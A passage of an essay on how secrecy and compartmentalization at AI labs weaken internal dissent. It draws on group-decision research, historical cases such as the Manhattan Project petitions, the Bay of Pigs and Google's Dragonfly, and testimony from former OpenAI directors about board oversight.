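Employees inside a compartment have the facts, and some may object. But if 30 people know about a test result and three of them have argued that it should stop a release, those three will be obvious suspects for the leak if a news article makes the same argument. OpenAI's leak-tracing tool could quickly list the 30. If 1,000 people had seen the result, more of them would probably have made the same objection, and each would attract less suspicion.

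Because a written objection could leak, a careful employee might raise a concern aloud with one manager instead of writing it down for the whole project. This protects the employee, but other members of the project never see the objection, and a later reviewer finds no record of it.

Fear of speaking up is common even in workplaces with no special secrecy. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarises a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, who interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries and found that 85% had stayed silent about a concern at work. Morrison and Milliken cite an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Neither result shows how much secrecy adds to the problem, but they suggest that many employees at an AI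 lab would keep concerns to themselves even if the lab restricted no information.

Employees may also overestimate the danger of dissenting. In an example from Morrison and Milliken, someone voices dissent and soon fails to get an expected promotion. Colleagues conclude that the dissent was why, and the rumour spreads whether or not it is true. Compartments make such a rumour harder to check.

Employees may enjoy being read in to a restricted project and not want to lose that access. In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey describe how keeping a secret together can create a group identity among those who know it, and how knowing one can be thrilling. They call the boundaries that secrecy creates in an organisation "epistemic compartmentalization" and the connections it creates "cabling". Members of a restricted project are connected to one another and often to senior leaders. Someone who becomes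 known as difficult might not get into the next project, and would then lose access to the information that made their objections worth hearing.

Members of a compartment can't easily get a second opinion. A researcher who finds a test result alarming may want to ask a trusted colleague whether the alarm is justified. If the colleague is outside the project, asking may break the rules. The researcher must then either object without knowing whether the worry is sound or drop the matter.

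### Do the experiments apply to AI labs?

These experiments tested people such as psychology students and paid online participants, not employees of an AI lab. Students choosing an imaginary president have little at stake and have worked together for about an hour at most. Lab employees are experts who may discuss the same model for months.

The experiments probably understate the problem in two ways. The students left out the facts that mattered even though they were free to share everything, whereas employees in a compartment are required to withhold such facts from people outside it. The students also knew who the other members were, but employees under the strictest rules in the RAND report would not.

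In a November 2026 experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) recruited 414 people online and divided them into groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone could see four facts about each candidate, and each member had two more that the others lacked. Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate. On average, these groups mentioned only 1.7 of the six privately held facts about that candidate.

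Other groups had an AI facilitator in their chat. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It had no information about the candidates beyond what members said. Of these groups, 56.5% chose correctly, and the success rate was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Better-run meetings can therefore bring out some of the facts that are scattered among members. But these members were allowed to speak, and encouragement achieves little when an engineer is quiet because of a non-disclosure agreement.

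In another respect the experiments may exaggerate the problem, because researchers distribute the facts to mislead people. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven points for option A and four for option B. If three people each know three points for A and two for B, they will all prefer A, which is correct, even if they never share anything. Dividing information harms a decision only when the facts each person sees favor a different option than the full set does.

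How much missing information weakens dissent depends heavily on whether AI labs confine bad news to separate teams more than good news. There are reasons to think they might. A high benchmark score helps sell a model, so the company has reason to tell the whole staff. A way around the model's safeguards is dangerous to spread, so the team that found it may be the only one that knows. A company is also more likely to present a success at an all-hands meeting than an unexplained failure. But the November 2026 debates over unreleased models show that alarming results do spread, at least among some employees. Nobody outside the labs can say which kind of news spreads further on average.

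#### Can a leader put the facts together?

In the release example, a chief executive who reads all three teams' reports will see four facts for release and six against, without any engineer having to break a rule. If the executive then decides well, it may not matter that each team would have approved the release.

A chief executive who sees every fact can correct the teams' mistake, but may well repeat it if some facts are missing. Suppose the four favourable facts always arrive and the chief executive counts every fact equally. The case against release then looks stronger only if at least five of the six adverse facts also arrive. If each adverse fact has an independent 80% chance of arriving, that happens about 66% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it happens about 11% of the time.

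Leaders also differ greatly in how well they extract information from their teams. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested 249 people on a version of the hidden-profile task in which a leader questions three followers and makes the final decision. Each person led several teams of people and several teams of AI agents. Leaders one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six) solved 53% of the problems. Those one standard deviation below average solved 10%, and their answers were often close to guesses.

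Leaders who asked more questions did better, but how much they talked made no difference. People who overrated their own performance were somewhat more eager to lead. The puzzles were much simpler than judging an AI model. Still, a company that relies on its chief executive to combine the facts needs a skill that many people who want to lead lack.

Unlike the experiment's leaders, a chief executive choosing between a release and a delay usually has a reason to prefer one answer. Vaughan writes that in both shuttle disasters, engineers raised their concerns with managers responsible for schedule as well as safety. The managers restated the existing view that the risk was acceptable, which showed everyone else what answer they wanted. Morrison and Milliken write that managers who seek feedback tend to ask people who share their outlook. An AI executive could have access to every compartment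 and still hear mainly from people who favour a release.

NASA also had a channel to senior management that seems to have worked for a time. During the Apollo programme, department heads at the Marshall Space Flight Center exchanged notes each week with their director, Wernher von Braun. Hyde reports in *Silent Dissent* that some scholars distinguish these "Monday Notes", which worked, from the later "weekly notes", which broke down.

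### The case for small, informed groups

Defenders of compartments can accept most of this and still prefer a small group with complete information to a large one whose members each have only part of it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of the fully informed four-person groups chose the best candidate. A compartment of 30 people who can all read every test result might debate a model better than 1,000 employees who have each heard a little about it.

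*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that larger groups (eight people rather than three, for example) typically talk longer and spend more of that time on facts everyone already knows. They don't necessarily bring out more of the facts only one member knows, or make better decisions.

Familiarity can help a group use information that is scattered among its members. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a fictional case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups of people who knew one another did better when each member held clues that the others lacked. The familiar groups pooled their information, while the strangers only added up their opinions. This gives some support to the idea that a close team argues more frankly. But groups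 of two acquaintances and one stranger also did well with scattered clues, so a lab might be able to bring an outsider into a restricted project without harming the discussion.

These groups held every clue between them, but a real project team may not. The call on the night before Challenger's launch was small and private, yet it produced neither complete information nor frankness. Thirty-four people in three locations joined, about as many as in the imaginary compartment of 30. According to Vaughan, nobody had told any safety representative about the call. Some participants had relevant information but didn't feel able to speak because of their rank, location or field.

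A team that stays together for years may also stop questioning its shared assumptions. Morrison and Milliken suggest that top managers hold such assumptions more deeply the longer they have worked together. Their claim is theoretical, and it doesn't contradict the result about acquaintances. People who know one another well may find it easier to mention a fact that only one of them knows, but harder to challenge a belief they all hold.

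Wide access makes leaks more likely, as Dario Amodei's leaked essay illustrates. There is less evidence that it causes posturing, where people argue to impress onlookers instead of to settle the question. Posturing is plausible in a company-wide forum, but none of the experiments above compared a group that had an audience with one that didn't.

Frank argument can be unpleasant in a small group too. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using devil's advocacy, a method that builds in opposition to the favoured option, made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which might make their decisions harder to carry out. In a restricted project, someone who argues against the plan may have to work with the same few colleagues for months and can't complain about them to anyone outside.

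The loss of Columbia is a difficult case for critics of compartments because dissent failed even though information about the danger was widely shared. Video of foam debris striking the shuttle after its launch in 2003 circulated widely inside NASA, and the agency had 16 days before the shuttle was due to return. Vaughan describes how engineers asked for satellite images of the damage and managers blocked the request because the engineers hadn't followed the proper procedure. Safety staff attended the management meetings but raised no challenge. Far more people knew about the danger to Columbia than had known about the Challenger call, and they had days instead of hours to discuss it.

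In both the Challenger and Columbia cases, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The Columbia engineers needed satellite images of the shuttle to prove it, and the same managers controlled whether they could get them. An AI lab could have this problem even if every employee can read its test reports, if staff who distrust a result need an executive's permission to rerun the test.

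## What did secrecy do to internal debate in earlier projects?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented case of people inside a secret project arguing over how to use what they had made. The petitions signed by scientists who objected still survive. Four later cases are less well documented: the CIA-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and a small AI research institute that stopped publishing most of its work in 2018. For each, we can ask whom the leaders excluded, what relevant knowledge those people had, whether anyone objected, and whether the objection reached whoever was deciding.

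### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's exception

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, feared that enemy spies would piece the project together from stray phrases, names and places, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Workers therefore learned only what their jobs required, and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it kept scientists working on their own problems instead of everyone else's.

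The rule probably hindered most of the workforce very little. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial but only one of many critical components. A construction worker at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that processed uranium, could do the job without knowing its purpose. The local newspaper later reported that workers saw huge quantities of material go into the plants while nothing seemed to come out.

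Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had looser internal rules. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let people read any written material that would help them work more effectively and did not regulate conversation, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer answered that it raised morale, and they compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

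Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union, unaware of each other. Their spying justified Groves's fears, but it doesn't settle whether the colloquium was a mistake. The compromise would not have kept them out, since they were scientists, and both presumably knew a good deal about the bomb's design from their own work.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, argued after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. If he was right, the Americans could have tested it around January 1944, well before Germany surrendered. His estimate can't be tested, and he disliked the army's rules for other reasons too. The ban on discussing production schedules at Los Alamos makes some delay plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how long the delay was.

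In 1912 and 1913, the British navy chose a system for aiming its warships' guns while keeping both the candidates and the selection process secret. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter from a US guide to classifying information, identifies this secrecy as a major reason the navy chose an inferior system, which hurt it badly at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

### What the Chicago scientists asked for

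The most famous dissent in the Manhattan Project began after Arthur Compton, director of the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told his staff about strategy. The laboratory had done much of the early work on reactors and plutonium, and Compton sat on a four-member scientific panel advising the Interim Committee, which was considering atomic policy for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. On 2 June 1945 he briefed his staff on the committee's findings, and the briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

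By the time he told them, the Interim Committee had favoured, on 1 June, using the bomb as soon as possible on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

Within ten days a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck had written a 16-page secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the way the United States first revealed the bomb might decide whether other countries would ever agree to control it. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States might then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

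Their argument also worked for people who had no hope of international control. If an arms race was coming anyway, they wrote, the United States should delay its start, because the American lead would grow as long as other countries didn't know that the bomb worked. They estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so on this question people outside the decision had knowledge that was very important to it.

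The scientists also had no access to the military intelligence on whether Japan was close to surrender. Even the four panel members who advised in favour of using the bomb lacked it, though their advice depended on it. Oppenheimer, one of the four, testified in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

In mid-July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled the laboratory on how to use the weapon. Eight section chiefs showed the questions to some members of their groups, one person at a time. Each voter put a number in an envelope, and Daniels had every copy of the questions destroyed. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

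| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
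| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. But the result depends on how the 69 people who chose "a military demonstration in Japan" understood the phrase, which could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy to Groves, added the first two rows together and later wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows instead gives 72% who wanted some kind of demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use. A discussion could have cleared up what people meant, but Daniels had polled them privately on a secret question.

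Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to President Truman. He had inferred that a test was near when the authorities suddenly banned phone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. The first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It received 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the Atomic Archive's note on Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*.

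He then rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. A modern transcription lists 70 signers, including a technician, at least two soldiers assigned to the laboratory, and the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner.

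At Oak Ridge, 18 people signed a petition dated 13 July asking for convincing warnings before any attack. At least 67 people there signed another, asking the United States to describe and demonstrate the weapon first. Howard Gest, one of the 67, counted the names in the National Archives decades later. With the 70 from Chicago, there were about 155 signatures for some limit on how the bomb was first used. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* gives a slightly lower total because he counts 67 in Chicago.

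At Oak Ridge, the chemist George Parker and D. S. Ballantine disagreed and wrote a counterpetition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. They argued that if management let one such petition pass, everyone might feel free to broadcast an opinion. The accusation let them attack the petition without answering its argument, though Parker argued elsewhere that using the bomb would win the war and help to tame the Soviet Union.

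### How the petition missed the president

Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson's office on 12 June with his own summary. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that Compton said the committee wanted an international agreement to outlaw the bomb's use in war, and that he warned that delay would cost lives. He left out the conditions under which Franck's committee would have accepted an attack. Two weeks later Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, told Stimson that the report rejected use against any enemy country at that time. A reader who trusted either summary would have thought the committee had ruled out an attack, when it had proposed what should happen first.

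A military censor also inked out one full sentence of the text and softened another. Franck's committee had written that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone", and the censor replaced the last words with a phrase about tactical considerations.

Compton treated the petition in a similar way. He reported that Szilard had first asked that the bomb not be used in the war and had backed down when colleagues refused to sign. Kirstein calls this a misreading, because even in the first version Szilard wrote that the United States might have to reconsider if Japan refused to surrender. This is slightly unfair to Compton, since the request itself was unconditional in the first version and Szilard did soften it to gain support. But Kirstein is right that the petition Compton was supposed to deliver left the president free to use the bomb.

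Szilard had wanted to bypass the army, but his colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton the signed copy in a sealed envelope for the president. Compton passed the papers to Nichols on 24 July. Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July, the day the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August. Groves kept them until 1 August, when they reached Stimson's office. Harrison put them in a secret file. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

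Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to Truman, with suitable comments. He thought this would make it easier to "control the individual activities of the various scientists" and keep them to proper channels. In a memorandum of May 1946, R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained that nobody did so because the proper authorities had already settled the question, scientists had been able to speak through the scientific panel, and the president was abroad.

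The second reason is weak, because the panel had advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the panel also told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed and that some wanted a purely technical demonstration, so senior officials heard about the demonstration idea even though the petition went into a file. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. The petition would probably not have changed his mind, especially since he would have read it less than three weeks before the attack.

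Groves was used to deciding what his superiors heard. In an interview kept by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said he would not have told Stimson "anything about what really counted". He sometimes spoke with Harvey Bundy, one of Stimson's assistants, and assumed that Bundy kept Stimson informed.

Groves also targeted Szilard. On 4 July, while the petition was circulating, he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, about a past meeting with Szilard. The editor of Groves (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, reads the letter as a search for grounds to act against him. After the war, officials listed the petition's signers, marking each as important or not important and noting when some had left the project. The transcriber of the petition infers that the lists were used for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge but regards the lists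 as continuing surveillance, which would also have given signers reason to be nervous.

When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified again. Szilard asked why, since it contained no secrets. An officer replied that he couldn't know Groves's reasons but assumed Groves was concerned that readers might infer there had been dissension, which might have slowed the work. The petition stayed classified until 1958.

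### Why Los Alamos stayed quieter

At Los Alamos, sharing technical information was not enough to produce strategic debate. The laboratory had the colloquium, and its scientists knew better than anyone what the bomb would do, but it was not the centre of the dissent and no petition circulated there.

One reason is that scientists in Chicago had more time. According to the CERN Courier, they had largely solved their main problems and could discuss what would follow. Los Alamos was rushing to prepare the July test and then to deliver two bombs, so few people there probably had a free week to draft a report on arms control.

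The two directors also behaved differently, though both favoured using the bomb. Compton summarised his staff's views badly, but he briefed them, suggested the poll and sent their papers to Washington. When a copy of Szilard's petition reached the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer dissuaded him from circulating it. Kirstein says Oppenheimer believed scientists should not try to influence such decisions. According to other accounts, Oppenheimer formally banned the petition, but Gest thinks this is wrong. Informal persuasion from him may have worked better than a ban, given how his colleagues felt about him.

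*Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) collects many tributes to his leadership from people who worked at Los Alamos. It also describes a young, isolated community that worked and partied hard. One resident recalled, "We were having the time of our lives." The paper is about charisma rather than dissent, but people who admire their director and love their work are perhaps less likely to organise against its purpose. The open colloquium may even have made such opposition less likely by making the laboratory feel like a free scientific community, though the talk stayed on how to build the bomb.

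Secrecy hid some of the dissent at Los Alamos. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. According to Kirstein, the authorities threatened him with arrest if he discussed his reasons, so he told people he was leaving to reunite his family in Europe. His colleagues lost the chance to debate his reasons, and a historian counting the objections voiced at the time would have missed his.

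These explanations are hard to rank because Chicago and Los Alamos differed in all of these ways at once. Szilard and Franck also happened to be in Chicago. At Oak Ridge, where Wigner brought a copy of the petition, dozens signed before the military reportedly stopped it circulating. That suggests other sites had potential dissenters who needed someone to bring them a petition to sign.

### The Bay of Pigs

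On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. The planners had hoped the landing would set off wider resistance, so the strength of Castro's support was a central question.

Nobody consulted the people best able to answer this question. Robert Amory, who headed the CIA's analysts, had no official part in the operation. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, recalls in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that he asked whether his Cuba specialists could study the idea, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were allowed to know about it. Those analysts had the kind of information that matters in a hidden profile, but the secrecy rules kept them from learning that anyone needed it.

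Some people still objected to the plan. Senator William Fulbright, who had learned of it largely from press reports, gave President Kennedy a memorandum against it and spoke at a meeting on 4 April. The White House aide Arthur Schlesinger also objected in writing but said little in the meetings, and he later reproached himself for that. Kennedy went ahead after hearing the objections.

In one of the two official inquiries that followed, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, blamed the agency mainly for poor organisation and staffing and for failing to give policymakers a realistic picture. He also found that it had collected too little information about Castro's strength and misjudged what it had. Excluding analysts falls under that last criticism, but it was only one of many faults.

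General Maxwell Taylor's inquiry for Kennedy put more weight on secrecy, but on secrecy towards the outside world rather than within the government. The government had restricted air strikes so that it could deny involvement, which left Castro with aircraft that sank or drove off the exiles' supply ships, and the landing force ran short of ammunition. Taylor's group concluded that officials should have recognised months earlier that an operation of this size could not stay covert. Telling every analyst in Washington about the plan would not have removed this kind of secrecy, but those analysts might have asked whether the plan still made sense under the restrictions.

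### The Iran hostage rescue

In April 1980 the US military tried to rescue American hostages held in Tehran. The plan needed at least six working helicopters at a desert landing site, and eight set out. Only five were fit to continue, so the commanders called the mission off. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, and eight servicemen died.

Admiral James Holloway led a group of six officers who reviewed the mission that summer. They accepted the need for strict secrecy but found that planners had taken it too far in several places. No independent group of qualified people outside the Joint Chiefs of Staff had tested the plan, so the planners were in effect reviewing their own work. The components never rehearsed the whole operation together in one place.

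The clearest example concerned the weather. The helicopter pilots flew into clouds of suspended dust that they did not expect, although forecasters had included the possibility in the plan's weather annex. Pilots normally talk directly to forecasters, but the organisers had cut that link for security and passed the information through intermediaries. One pilot, whose helicopter would have given the mission the six it needed, turned back in the dust with failing instruments. He later said he would have continued if he had known that the air was clear at the landing site.

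Holloway's group blamed secrecy for only part of the failure. It named the unexpected rate of helicopter breakdowns and the poor visibility as the direct causes, and thought more spare helicopters would have helped. Secrecy mattered indirectly, because an outside reviewer might have asked for the spares.

President Carter's advisers endorsed the 1980 Iran hostage rescue mission on 11 April while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who opposed it, was away. Carter heard Vance's objections when he returned but did not change the decision, and Vance resigned. His objections were diplomatic, such as the danger to Americans still in Iran, and he could not have supplied what the pilots lacked.

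### Google's Dragonfly

Google began work in 2017 on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would remove results the Chinese government censored. Ryan Gallagher revealed the project in The Intercept on 1 August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it.

In a later article, Gallagher cited four people who had worked on the project. They said executives had kept members of the privacy and security teams out of key meetings and tried to sideline a privacy review. One of them, the engineer Yonatan Zunger, said on the record that he was concerned the Chinese authorities could use the service to identify people by their searches. Google replied that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers and had not decided to launch anything. Both accounts could be true, because a company can consult engineers about encryption without asking them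 whether it should build the product.

The disclosure of Dragonfly spread the argument from a few reviewers to employees across the company. Within weeks, about 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information "to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. Some may have been building parts of Dragonfly without knowing it. A research scientist, Jack Poulson, resigned. In November, employees published an open letter calling on Google to cancel the project.

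A more ordinary office dispute seems to have stopped Dragonfly. In December The Intercept reported that its developers had been studying searches from a Chinese website that Google owned, without the privacy team's knowledge. The team objected, the developers lost access to the data, and the company moved engineers to other work. In July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had terminated the project.

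American politicians had also attacked Dragonfly, and Google never said which pressure was decisive, so the outcome can't be attributed to the staff alone. But unlike Szilard, the privacy team had formal authority over the use of data, which it could exercise once it knew what was happening. The employees who protested against Google's 2026 Pentagon contract had no such authority and learned of the contract too late.

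### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to study the dangers of highly capable AI. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. His main worry was that a better understanding of AI might help other people build it before anyone could make it safe. He also wanted researchers to think freely, without asking at each step whether an idea would be safe to publish.

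The second reason, which the generals never gave, is that researchers may be more willing to write down half-formed or alarming thoughts if they know that nothing will leave the building by default. This can help debate, provided colleagues inside the building can read what they write.

Researchers at MIRI often couldn't discuss their work with one another, according to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there until 2017. In an October 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that many colleagues had been working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since even a refusal to answer could reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, researchers were told to describe their work to an executive, who would introduce people with related projects. If the executive missed a connection, neither researcher would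 know about the other's related work.

Taylor also disagreed with the institute about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it was to discuss AI openly. She says colleagues tried hard to persuade her and told her she was endangering the world by talking about AI even in the abstract. On that view, arguing against secrecy would itself violate it. Parker and Ballantine had accused Szilard of much the same thing.

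Her account is one person's recollection, and she left before Soares announced the formal policy. Many replies discussed her mental health crisis in 2017 and how much MIRI's culture had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who knew many of the people involved, thought a social circle outside the institute had more influence. He may be right, but that wouldn't change how the no-asking rule would affect a discussion between colleagues.

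In December 2020 MIRI said that its private research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Outsiders couldn't tell whether open criticism would have exposed the problems sooner, and public research on hard questions often fails too.

### What carries over to AI labs

| Case | Whom leaders kept out | What those people could have added | Who objected, and to what effect |
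|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Most scientists, from the discussion of how to use the bomb | How soon rivals would catch up, and how an attack might affect arms control | About 155 signatures; officials read slanted summaries, and the petition never reached Truman |
| Bay of Pigs | CIA analysts and State Department specialists | The strength of Castro's support | Fulbright and Schlesinger; Kennedy heard them and went ahead |
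| Iran rescue | Independent reviewers; forecasters had no direct contact with pilots | The dust, and the need for spare helicopters | Vance; Carter heard him and went ahead |
| Dragonfly | Nearly all staff, and reportedly some privacy and security reviewers | Risks to Chinese users | A few reviewers, then about 1,400 staff; Google ended the project |
| MIRI | Colleagues outside each secret project | Unknown | Taylor, at least; the policy went ahead |

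All three presidents heard an objection from someone senior. Truman's came from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, who wanted to warn Japan before any attack. Bard got a meeting at the White House, where he argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. The Chicago scientists, who went through official channels, got no meeting. Under secrecy, leaders in these cases still heard from statesmen about whether an operation was wise, but not from the people who could have corrected its factual assumptions. An AI lab's chief executive who argues every week with a few trusted deputies could easily be missing the same kind of correction.

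The Los Alamos colloquium is probably the closest match to daily life at an AI lab. Researchers can talk freely about methods, admire their leaders and work towards a deadline, yet never discuss whether to release the result. If AI labs are like Chicago, the people most likely to raise that question are those who have finished their part of the work.

Wartime law is the part of the comparison that applies least to AI companies. Every copy of the Franck Report carried a warning under the Espionage Act, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and residents at first could leave the area only in emergencies. Some of the scientists were soldiers under orders. An AI company can sue or fire an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it normally can't have someone arrested for explaining why they resigned. This difference may shrink, since the 2026 export order at Anthropic shows that a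 government can add legal force to a company's secrecy.

Wartime secrecy also had a justification that companies can't automatically claim. Most Manhattan Project scientists accepted the rules because they believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and Szilard based his petition partly on the fact that this race was over. A lab may say it is racing China or a competitor, but its employees are free to doubt that and to work elsewhere.

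That freedom gives AI researchers bargaining power that Rotblat never had. He could leave, but he couldn't take his skills to a rival bomb project or tell his colleagues why he was going. A company that depends on a few hundred people whom its competitors would gladly hire has to take some account of their objections, as Google did in 2018. But that freedom also makes secrecy more attractive to the company, because any researcher who learns a technique may soon take it to a competitor. It also makes it easy for the most worried people to leave, after which they can no longer object from inside.

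## Does compartmentalization concentrate strategic judgment in a few leaders?

Executives could decide what their AI companies built and released long before those companies had strict access rules, and most employees never had a vote. But the rules may take away other people's ability to tell whether the executives are deciding well.

Suppose a company has ten compartments with 30 people in each. Its decision to release a model depends on how it trained the model, how the model behaved in tests, and what it has promised a large customer. If those facts belong to three different compartments, each of the 300 employees knows at most one of them. Only the executives can see all three. Everyone else has to rely on a summary that the executives write or commission. An employee who doubts the summary can ask for access to the facts, but the executives, or managers they appoint, decide whether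 to grant it. The same few people therefore make the decision, describe the evidence for it, and choose who may check their description.

Letting people belong to several compartments would help, but only with a lot of overlap. If each employee belongs to two of the ten, about seven people share any given pair of compartments, but nobody knows all three facts the release depends on. If each belongs to three, there are 120 possible combinations, so two or three employees will know all three facts. But 90 people then know each secret instead of 30. At the earlier illustrative leak rate of 0.2% a year per person, the annual chance that a given secret leaks rises from about 6% to about 16%.

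Labs restrict access, and managers decide whom to admit. The claim that only leaders see the whole picture rests mostly on reasoning, and it is probably too strong for labs today. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee already closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an informed outsider and the chief executive, and some employees told Axios in November 2026 that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Executives who are allowed to read everything won't have time to. But the argument that compartmentalization concentrates judgment doesn't depend on leaders being well informed, only on a rule that stops everyone else from combining the facts. If leaders haven't combined them either, nobody has, and the company is worse off.

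### What OpenAI's directors say they didn't know

A board of directors can normally replace the chief executive, so it should be a good check on one who uses the position badly. OpenAI's board was supposed to be an especially strong check. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control so that the mission would come before investors' returns. This history comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

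On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him eventually left the board.

Former OpenAI directors gave fuller accounts in 2026, when they testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought over its conversion to a for-profit company. Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about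 the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

The complaint went beyond one launch. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. One former director who had voted to dismiss him spoke of a "toxic culture of lying", Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

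Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave an example of what can go wrong when people have to trust a leader's summary. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Dupré, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip that review. Few people at OpenAI were better placed to know about a new model, yet she had to rely on Altman's account of the legal advice unless she asked the lawyers herself, which she could not have done if that advice had been in a compartment closed to her.

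Hao describes a similar problem with Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. After OpenAI agreed to the deal, some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI thought Microsoft had received more access to the company's technology than Altman had told them it would, 中国企业家杂志 reports.

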